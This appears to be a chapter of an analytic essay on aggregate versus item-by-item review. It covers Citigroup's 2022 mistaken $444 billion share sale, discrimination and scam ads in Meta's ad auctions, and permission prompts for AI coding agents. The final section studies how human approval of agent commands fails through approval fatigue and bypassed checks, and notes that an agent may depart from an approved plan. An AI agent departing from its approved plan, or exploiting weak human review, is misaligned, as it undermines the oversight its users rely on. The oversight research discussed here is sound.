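A trading pause is a simple form of aggregate review. The price reflects everybody's orders, so the exchange doesn't have to work out which order is causing trouble or whether any single order is faulty. But the exchange can pause trading only after the price has moved, and it can't tell from the price alone whether the cause was a mistake or bad news. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke, applies before orders reach the market.

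### Citigroup enters $444 billion

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London firm to sell futures on a world share index. A trader on the Delta 1 desk set out to offset part of the resulting risk by selling a basket of European shares, starting with $58 million. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024).

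The order system had one box for a basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies across 13 countries.

The trader did check the total. The field that showed it normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and carried on. Several other fields on the screen showed the true value.

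At 8:56 a box appeared listing 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. A warning at the bottom came from a $100 million soft limit on the value of the whole basket, but it showed no figure because of the missing market data. The missing data had weakened two checks on the total at the same time, a small example of correlated errors.

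The next screen did show the total. It asked the trader to confirm 291 orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The trader may have been used to clicking through such warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, also investigated Citigroup. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a trader on the same desk dismissed a warning in November 2020 and later explained that traders saw it often. This looks like approval fatigue. Citigroup's internal auditors had also found in 2020 that its European managers did not check whether traders' overrides were appropriate, so nobody was reviewing these small decisions together.

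| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits on single items stopped part | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading program refused part (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading program accepted the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| Program sold shares before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

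### Limits on each item and on the whole basket

Citigroup's hard limits on single items removed over half the value of the basket. They blocked any order for more than $2 billion of one company's shares, or more than 200 million shares. But the average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, below the dollar limit. The trader had meant to enter orders averaging about $166,000. A $2 billion limit on each item would allow a basket of 349 items to reach $698 billion.

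In London, Citigroup had no hard limit on the total value of the basket. Its Delta 1 desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order before any reached the trading program.

Citigroup also had a limit on single orders that would have blocked the whole basket if it had applied, according to the FCA. Citigroup compared each order with the average number of that company's shares traded in a day. Orders above 30% of that average set off a soft warning. A hard limit blocked orders above 95%, but only if they went straight to the market and not through the slicing program. Perhaps Citigroup considered large orders safer if a program was going to spread them over a day.

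| Limit | In London on May 2, 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one item | $2 billion, hard | With the limit on the number of shares, stopped 58 of 349 orders |
| One item as a share of daily trading | 30%, soft | Trader overrode it; a 95% hard limit would have stopped everything |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million, soft | Trader overrode a warning that gave no figure; New York's $4 billion hard limit would have stopped everything |

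Citigroup's error was visible in each order, unlike Knight's, where a single order for 100 shares looked normal. Each Citigroup order was thousands of times too large, which triggered 711 warnings. The checks on individual orders failed because a person could dismiss nearly all of them with one click, and because the main hard limit was the same for every company, however few of its shares people usually traded.

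Within two weeks Citigroup had added the $4 billion basket limit and the 95% limit in London, and had cut the limit on each item to $250 million. A limit on each item doesn't cap the total unless the number of items is also limited, so the new item limit alone would still allow a 349-item basket of $87 billion, 1,500 times what the trader intended.

A $4 billion basket limit would still allow some large mistakes. Citigroup lost $48 million after the program sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, and a mistaken basket of that size would be well within the limit. A bank that trades large baskets every day can't set the limit close to the $58 million this trader meant to sell, so it needs checks on single items to catch smaller errors.

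### When splitting gets round a limit

Exchanges also limit the size of single orders, but a broker can send several. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy 3,516,027 shares of one company and sell the same number, to move the holding from another bank. The exchange rejected the buy order because it exceeded a limit of €20 million per order. Citigroup's staff split the order in two, and the first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction with no price limit. They sent the second part too late, and did not notice in time that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale.

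Buying 2 million shares without selling any pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, an internal review concluded that Citigroup's systems should have been able to divide such trades into pieces small enough for the exchange to accept, which would have helped to keep the purchase and the sale together. The exchange's limit therefore affects how a bank divides an order but doesn't restrict how much it can buy in total.

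Three years later, a fault at Citigroup produced 1,066,493 child orders in one company's shares, at about 600 a second. Staff had asked for a check on parent orders to be removed from the router because another system already performed it. A software bug then also disabled several checks on child orders, including the one for duplicates. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alerts because the alerts came from a control that no longer worked. The exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup's staff then cancelled the parent order, which ended all the child orders at once. This worked because the system still recorded which parent order the child orders came from.

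### More than a thousand alerts

The people monitoring Citigroup's trading on May 2, 2022 had plenty of information. Within six seconds of the start of the sale, the trading program generated 284 alerts, each about an order for more than $25 million. The monitoring screen showed that the orders all came from one trader on one desk.

The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared, it had handed over to a desk that usually served outside clients. Staff there did not pass on the 284 alerts or the later ones about suspended orders. They were answering clients' questions about the sudden fall in European shares, while phoning other desks and checking the news to find the cause.

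A separate team watched for signs of a disorderly market, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the other eight at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. Nobody answered, and the team followed up four hours later.

Citigroup's systems produced more than 1,200 messages about one typing error, including the 711 warnings, and none of them led anyone to stop the sale. Splitting the basket into hundreds of orders had also split the warning into many smaller ones. A single alert that one trader was selling $189 billion of shares would have been much harder to overlook.

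The PRA found a similar gap in Citigroup's software testing. Citigroup tested each system separately and did not follow an order through all of them. A test that did so could have shown what would happen to a mistaken basket as it passed from the order system to the trading program and the exchanges.

### Fourteen minutes to notice

Cutting the sale into small orders did limit the damage. The trading program planned to spread the $189 billion over the rest of the day, following the usual trading pattern of each company's shares. When the trader cancelled the sale at 9:10, about 14 minutes after it began, the program had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the total.

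The slices were only part of the reason for this. European markets had about seven and a half hours of trading left, so selling at an even pace would have sold roughly 3%, or nearly $6 billion, in the time the order ran. Automatic controls had suspended 242 of the 284 orders, many of them because the program was sending orders too quickly. These controls work only on an order that takes time to carry out.

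Another control suspended trading in a company's shares if the price moved more than a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. It stopped eight orders worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup had raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since. A 5% limit would have stopped more of the orders.

Even so, the sale did harm quickly. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from the previous day's close within five minutes of the sale's start. Many small sell orders can still overwhelm buyers, as they did in 2010.

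The trader who had made the mistake stopped the sale. At 9:07 the trader opened a screen showing the desk's total exposure, to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected a positive figure of $1.075 billion, but the screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the sale.

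This is good evidence for aggregate review, but displaying the correct total wasn't enough, since the trader had already approved a screen that gave it as $196 billion. At 9:07, it helped that the trader had a particular figure in mind and compared it with the one on the screen. The earlier check against an expected figure failed only because the missing data happened to produce the number 58 million. It was also lucky that the trader looked at the exposure when they did, for a reason unrelated to the sale. A program could make the same comparison every few seconds.

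The FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together, the fines exceeded the $48 million trading loss. The FCA based its penalty on revenue since May 2013, when New York's limit on whole baskets took effect, from the desks that used the order system.

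## Programmatic advertising: harm that appears only in the totals

Share prices across Europe fell within minutes of Citigroup's mistaken sale, so anyone watching the market could tell that something was wrong. Programmatic advertising, in which software chooses an ad separately each time somebody opens a page or an app, has no such signal. A job ad can reach an audience that is 90% male even though nobody chose that audience and no single viewer sees anything odd.

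An employer who advertised a job in a newspaper decided who would hear about it by choosing the newspaper. A critic could examine that one decision by asking who read the paper. Automated auctions split it into thousands or millions of decisions, each about a single viewer.

### An auction for every viewing

To advertise on Facebook or Instagram, which Meta owns, an advertiser supplies text and a picture, describes the audience it wants, and sets a budget. Each time a user in that audience has a space to fill, Meta's software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

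total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Most advertisers let Meta bid for them within their budget, so Meta's models supply every number in the formula.

Suppose a sawmill wants to hire, and the software bids $2 for each click. It predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click. Leaving out the quality score, the ad is worth 2.4 cents when the viewer is a man and 1.6 cents when the viewer is a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 2 cents, the sawmill wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In practice, rival ads vary in value. If the best one is equally likely to be worth anything between 1 and 3 cents, the sawmill wins 70% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women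 up for auction, 70% of the people who see the ad are men. The auction therefore turns a modest difference in predicted interest into a larger difference in who learns about the job.

A person could not review these decisions as they happen. Meta (2026) describes using very large models to rank ads while keeping the delay for each request below a second. Reviewing the decisions afterwards would rarely be worth the money. In one set of experiments by Imana and colleagues, $20 bought about 1,500 showings, or 1.3 cents each. A reviewer who earned $20 an hour and spent ten seconds on each showing would cost 5.6 cents per showing, about four times what the showing itself cost. The loss from a wrong placement is also usually tiny. For example, a woman who misses one showing of the sawmill's ad would have had less than a 1% chance of clicking on it.

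### What reviewers check instead

Platforms focus on what many showings have in common. They review the ad before it runs, restrict the targeting options, and assess the advertiser. Checking an ad once is efficient because everyone sees the same text and picture, so one rejection can prevent a million bad showings.

Meta applies extra rules to ads for housing, jobs and credit, where American law prohibits discrimination. Advertisers must label these ads, and after lawsuits the company stopped letting them choose an audience by age, sex or postcode. But the sawmill in the example never asked to exclude women. A reviewer would have found an honest job ad from a real employer, aimed at all adults in the area, and would have been right to approve it.

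### Neutral targeting, skewed audiences

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether this happens on Facebook. They spent more than $8,500 on ads aimed at the same people regardless of sex or race, and measured who saw them.

Facebook reported viewers' sex but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using public voter records from North Carolina, they uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. When Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen an ad, for example, they could infer the viewer's probable race. They could not classify the viewers for about 10% of showings, which went to people outside the chosen areas.

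Researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five pictures, for 24 hours. All the ads targeted the same audience, had the same budget and bidding strategy, and ran at the same time, so they faced the same competition. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white, while the audience for janitor ads was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. Supermarket cashier ads reached an audience that was 85% female, and taxi ads reached one that was 75% Black.

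Ali and colleagues ran each housing ad twice, swapping which areas supplied the white and Black voters, so that local tastes in housing could not be mistaken for a racial difference. Some ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, close to the share for a plain ad that linked to Google. Others, aimed at the same people, reached an audience that was only 51% Black.

Another experiment shows how little a reviewer could learn from the ads. The researchers took pictures likely to interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that a person saw only a white square. They aimed these ads at all American adults, but the audience was about 60% male for the "male" squares and about 45% male for the "female" ones. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the picture data to choose viewers. In other ads, the skew was present before viewers had time to respond, so it came largely from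 the software's prediction.

The audience also depended on the size of the budget. The same ad's audience was over 55% male on the smallest budgets and under 45% male on the largest. Other advertisers compete harder for women, which makes them more expensive to reach, so a small employer may get a mostly male audience just because it has little money to spend.

Ali and colleagues studied their own ads and do not claim to know how housing or job ads in general are delivered. Not every skew is harmful, either. In the same study, an ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white, which may be what listeners want. Showing the lumber ad to any one man is also unobjectionable. The concern is that women have less chance to apply, which people can detect only by counting how many men and women saw the ad.

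A small sample can be enough to detect a skew. If 18 or more of 20 randomly chosen viewers of the lumber ad were men, an analyst would have strong evidence of one, because the chance of that result under balanced delivery is about 1 in 5,000. But the analyst has to examine the viewers, since reading more ads doesn't show who saw them.

The problem also occurs outside Facebook and in real advertising campaigns. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that used Google search ads to promote a website with advice and grants for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but between April and November 2024 Google consistently showed the ads more often to users it had labelled male.

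### A system that adjusts bids to fit the total

In June 2022 the United States sued Meta over its housing ads, and the two sides settled within a week. The complaint, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, alleged that Meta's software caused the people who saw a housing ad to differ by sex and race from those eligible to see it. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The settlement's more important term required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS).

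The VRS starts from the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. It works out what share of all the ads shown to these people went to each group. Once the housing ad is running, the system calculates each group's share of that ad's showings. The settlement calls the difference the "variance", though it is not the statistical variance that applies to a lender's losses. It is

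½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

If men have 50% of the eligible showings and 40% of the actual ones, the gap is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. To close it, the system would have to move 10% of all showings from women to men. An ad with a 90% male audience, like the lumber ads, would have a gap of 40% if the expected share was 50%.

To narrow the gap, the VRS multiplies the bid. In the sawmill example, raising the bid for women from $2 to $3 would make the ad worth 2.4 cents for a woman too, so men and women would see it equally often. In the real system, a model trained on past campaigns decides whether to raise or lower the bid, using a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the gap. The system does not receive each viewer's sex or race, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if it succeeds in narrowing the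 gap, the effect is the same as if it had used them directly.

This kind of aggregate review adjusts individual decisions while a campaign is still running, without anyone having to decide whether any particular showing of an ad was discriminatory. Imana and colleagues saw it take effect after a few hours.

The settlement also set targets for how many ads must have a small gap. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, reports the results for May to August 2024 in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the Justice Department accepted the choice.

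| Housing ads with more than 1,000 showings | Share that had to pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gap by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Gap by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Gap by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this offers limited reassurance because both used totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse tested Meta's methods, including the way it estimates race from surnames and postcodes, on artificial data, but it did not buy ads to see where they went.

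### What outside auditors found

Imana and colleagues did buy ads. They ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches on the VRS, and once without the label. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they advertised things other than housing, such as a hair product, golf and university courses. They ran 36 of these pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

Without the VRS, the racial gap exceeded 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the gap was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gap between the sexes was small even without the VRS. The result is partly circular, because the auditors could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience and estimated them by averaging the ads that the VRS had adjusted. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The experiment is good evidence that the VRS changes who sees an ad and makes the outcome more consistent,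 but weaker evidence that the outcome matches the eligible audience.

The VRS made delivery fairer, but its ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it. With an ad for a job or an apartment, the gap would narrow partly because fewer people heard about the opportunity.

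Meta extended the VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily, with no agreed targets. When the auditors ran the hair product ad with no label, 60% to 65% of its audience was Black. That share fell to 43% to 44% when they labelled it as a housing ad, but only to 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. So the VRS changed the audience much less where no court was enforcing a target, although this comparison rests on a single ad.

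The choice of total matters as well. The settlement counts showings rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a gap of zero. It also counts every ad equally, however often it was shown. To see what this could hide, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads. If the VRS left out the 19% of those ads with the most showings, 81% would still pass, but they would account for only about 21% of the showings. There is no evidence that Meta exploited this. Auditors who select invoices by value avoid this weakness, and the settlement could similarly have weighted ads by showings.

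The formula also ignores the direction of the gap. Suppose 1,000 housing ads each give Black users 9 percentage points less than their eligible share. Every ad passes the 10% test. Another 1,000 ads, half of them 9 points too low and half 9 points too high, would get the same score, though Black users would receive about their full share across that second set. The settlement moved review from each showing of an ad to the ad as a whole, but small errors in the same direction can still add up across ads.

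A simpler remedy is for advertisers to run separate campaigns for men and women, each with a fixed budget. Imana and colleagues found that dividing the budget by group reached more people in every group than the VRS did, and at a lower cost. How much to spend on reaching each group becomes a single decision that someone can question, rather than the result of thousands of auctions. Corpus and Koenecke's state agency tried a version in early 2025 that also included users whose sex Google could not guess, and it reduced the skew. But American advertisers may not target housing, job or credit ads by sex or race, so the rule that prevents deliberate exclusion also prevents them from using this method to correct the software's skew.

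The VRS never covered other fields, such as education. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired ads for for-profit colleges with ads for comparable public ones. Meta showed the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The skew grew when the ads used the colleges' own pictures.

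The settlement's term ran until June 27, 2026, according to a U.S. Department of Justice (2023) letter to the court. Shortly before that date, Corpus and Koenecke described the VRS as still in use. Meta's rules for developers still require advertisers to label housing, job and financial ads, and ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, recorded a help page about those categories in September. The labelling rule doesn't show whether the VRS still adjusts bids, or by how much. Now that the term is over, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or report its results.

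### Scam ads and the 95% rule

A single scam ad can do serious harm, and a careful reader can often recognize it as a scam. In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation based on Meta's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces it among the winning work for 2026.

According to the documents, Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans only those with an estimate of at least 95%. Likely fraudsters below that threshold can keep advertising but must pay more to win an auction, through what Meta calls "penalty bids". The penalty is meant to make fraud less profitable and show fewer of the ads. If it raised the price of each showing by 20% and cut showings by 30%, for example, Meta's revenue from these advertisers would fall by 16% rather than 30%.

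Meta estimated in December 2024 that it was showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. It estimated its revenue from them at about $7 billion a year, or roughly 0.13 cents per showing. Spending ten seconds reviewing each showing would take more than 5 million reviewers working eight-hour days. In a broader internal projection, Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

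Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not provide a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. He also said tests of penalty bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total ad revenue.

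### A thousand suspicious advertisers

Suppose Meta's systems estimate that each of 1,000 advertisers is 90% likely to be fraudulent, and that these estimates are accurate on average. None reaches the 95% threshold for a ban, so all 1,000 stay on the platform, including about 900 that are fraudulent.

Each decision may look reasonable by itself, because there is a 1 in 10 chance that the advertiser is honest. But if the errors are independent, the number of frauds among the 1,000 advertisers will almost certainly be between 870 and 930. Someone who sees all the files therefore knows that the platform is hosting hundreds of frauds, even though each file alone justifies only suspicion.

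A ban is the less harmful choice when

p × F > (1 − p) × H

where p is the chance of fraud, F is the harm a fraudulent advertiser does if it stays, and H is the harm of banning an honest one. At 95%, the two sides are equal if H is 19 times F. So the 95% rule minimises harm only if banning one honest business is as bad as leaving 19 frauds in place. That is hard to believe for most small advertisers, especially as Meta can reinstate an honest business but usually can't return money that a victim has sent to a criminal.

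Correlated errors could justify more caution. The 90% might mean that the software flagged all 1,000 advertisers for one shared feature, such as a new payment method, and that there is a 10% chance the feature doesn't indicate fraud. Then either all of them are frauds or none are, and a mass ban could remove 1,000 honest businesses at once. Investigating a few would soon show which.

Instead of banning or allowing an advertiser outright, Meta could also hold back its ads until a person has investigated. If an investigation cost $200 and gave a reliable answer, it would be worthwhile for an advertiser that is 90% likely to be fraudulent whenever the average fraud takes more than about $220 from its victims. One investigation covers every showing of the advertiser's ads, so the fraction of a cent that each showing earns is no reason to skip it. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in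 2025 had been bringing it $67 million a month.

### What splitting explains and what revenue explains

Splitting up decisions does explain part of the scam problem. Each user sees only their own screen, so a victim, a journalist or a regulator can't easily tell whether a bad ad is a rarity or one of billions. Personalisation also concentrates the harm on people who click on scam ads. According to the documents, they are likely to be shown more, because the software treats the click as a sign of interest. Any company that judges advertisers one at a time will also leave some frauds in place, whatever threshold it chooses, even if it has no financial reason to keep them.

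The lender's $34 million of new card debt might have escaped notice because nobody had the job of adding it up, but Meta's staff had estimated the number of scam ads, the revenue and the share that came from each country. Money heavily influenced what the company did with those estimates.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. Meta was then earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that it considered a higher legal risk. Under that limit, the team could have removed at most about 4% of this revenue, and less if it blocked some honest advertisers by mistake. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it did work as a limit, Meta had a control on a running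 total, which Knight Capital lacked, but that control capped the revenue lost to enforcement rather than the harm to users.

Meta's treatment of large accounts supports the same conclusion. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. This may have an innocent explanation, since a company that runs a million ads will attract more false alarms than one that runs a hundred. That would justify judging large advertisers by their rate of violations, but not reviewing them less closely.

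China provides the best evidence for separating the two explanations, because enforcement changed while the auctions stayed split. Facebook is blocked in China, but Chinese advertisers may still advertise abroad. In 2024 Meta calculated that 19% of its revenue from them came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. After the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, became involved, Meta disbanded the team and dropped other measures, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. On annual sales of about $18 billion, the ten points that the team removed were worth about $1.8 billion. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Other things may have changed in those months, but the drop shows that Meta could halve the problem without giving up automated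 auctions.

Rival platforms sell ads in a similar way but get different results. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that advertising scams was easier on Meta than on Google, though it gave no reasons. Consultants Meta hired to study the Chinese market reported that Google required thorough identity checks and that TikTok was stricter.

Some failures had little to do with small decisions. A Reuters reporter bought ads promising a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Anyone who read the ad could have recognised the problem, and one rejection would have stopped every showing. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's rule for ads from its main Chinese agencies left flagged ads running until a person gave them a second look, which could take days or never happen. This rule removed one of the advantages of small decisions, which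 is that people can stop partway.

### Pressure from regulators

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, according to its documents. According to one of them, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskier ads, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. The same document records that Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation, but Stone denied that this was company policy. Whatever the policy, a penalty smaller than the revenue gives a company little financial reason to lower its threshold.

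The documents also mention an SEC investigation into ads for financial scams. After the first Reuters story, two US senators asked the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to look into Meta's revenue from scams. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes another Reuters report, published on December 31, 2025, about a "playbook" for dealing with regulators. The playbook included tactics that made scam ads harder for regulators to find, while Meta resisted verifying every advertiser's identity for fear of losing revenue. Regulators who search for ads see only a sample, which is misleading if the company under review can influence what is in it.

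By May 2026 Meta was also facing lawsuits accusing it of profiting from fraudulent ads, according to the financial news site AllMind. The site summarised a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, on ads that deceived older Americans about Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The group counted more than 215 million views of these ads in a year. Meta removed many of them, but only after those ads had drawn 72 million views and an estimated $3.7 million in revenue.

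Meta set internal targets to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Based on its 2024 revenue, 5.8% would still be about $9 billion a year.

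## Coding agents that ask permission for each action

Meta's software shows ads too quickly for a person to approve each showing, but companies have tried having a person approve the actions of coding agents. These are AI systems that write and change software by running commands on a programmer's computer, and many of them ask the programmer for permission before running a command. This gives the programmer a chance to prevent every mistake, provided they are still paying attention after a hundred requests.

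### From one request to dozens of commands

Suppose a programmer at the lender types, "Update the library that calculates interest, and fix anything that breaks." The agent chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. It might search the code for files that use the library, read 15 of them, install the new version and run the tests. If 12 tests fail, it edits a file and reruns the tests for each failure, then saves the work and uploads it, for a total of 44 actions.

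The programmer could not have listed these actions in advance, because the agent chose most of them after seeing which tests failed. The phrase "anything that breaks" also doesn't imply any particular number of commands, so there is no total to check the actions against, as there is when a broker's program compares its child orders with a parent order for 1,000 shares.

A permission prompt shows one proposed action and asks whether the agent may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In the example, that would mean about 28 prompts for a fairly small job.

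The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show the command rather than its effect on the user's files. User review contributed to 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

### How people answer

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Careful users could also approve that many, since most commands are harmless. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

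For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents probably overstated their care, so they may review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

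This decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row is called approval fatigue, and it may have occurred with Citigroup's 711 warnings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability of approving actions one at a time.

Programmers vary their attention with the stakes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This roughly follows Deming's rule, but it works only if the programmer notices what kind of request it is.

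Many users bypass the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had set a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. These users had replaced hundreds of small decisions with one large one, and a programmer who makes that decision mid-task to stop the interruptions may give it no more thought than any other prompt.

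### Commands and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole job before starting. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and took this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That's plausible, because a plan describes the work in terms of what the programmer asked for. But the comparison doesn't show that people are better at finding mistakes in plans.

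Plans may simply deserve rejection more often than commands. Running a test is nearly always fine, while a safe plan may still take an approach the programmer dislikes. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, reviewers who made no mistakes would still produce Anthropic's figures. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach, since a user may mean either.

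The two percentages also count different things. A plan covers a whole job, and a prompt covers one step of it. Suppose a programmer refuses 3% of commands, independently of one another. The chance of refusing at least one in a job with n prompts is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 prompts, this is 39%, so a programmer could object to the same share of jobs either way, even though the two rejection rates look very different.

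A fair test would put the same mistake in a plan and in a command, and measure how often people notice it in each. It would also have to track what the agent does after approval, because the agent can depart from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A programmer who makes that assumption and reviews only the plan could miss actions that depart from it.

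### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command from a coding agent. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a project set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

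The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported in how many cases only one of the two caught the danger, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
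| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the automated check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, very little more than the check alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught only 6. The commands that were hard for the software were apparently hard for people too, which is another case of correlated errors weakening a second check.

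Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers, but it is still what we would expect from approval fatigue.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Giving them rest, or spreading the prompts among more people, might bring detection back to 17%, which would still be very poor.

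At these rates, asking a person may not be worth the interruption. Suppose each prompt takes 15 seconds of a programmer's time, which costs 25 cents at $60 an hour, and 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous. If the programmer caught every dangerous command, the prompts would save more than they cost as long as the average dangerous command would have done more than $250 of damage. That threshold rises to about $1,800 if the programmer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, and to $5,000 if they catch 5%.

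### How far the result carries

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a programmer working on their company's code. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also assessing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The 89% figure doesn't count the harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

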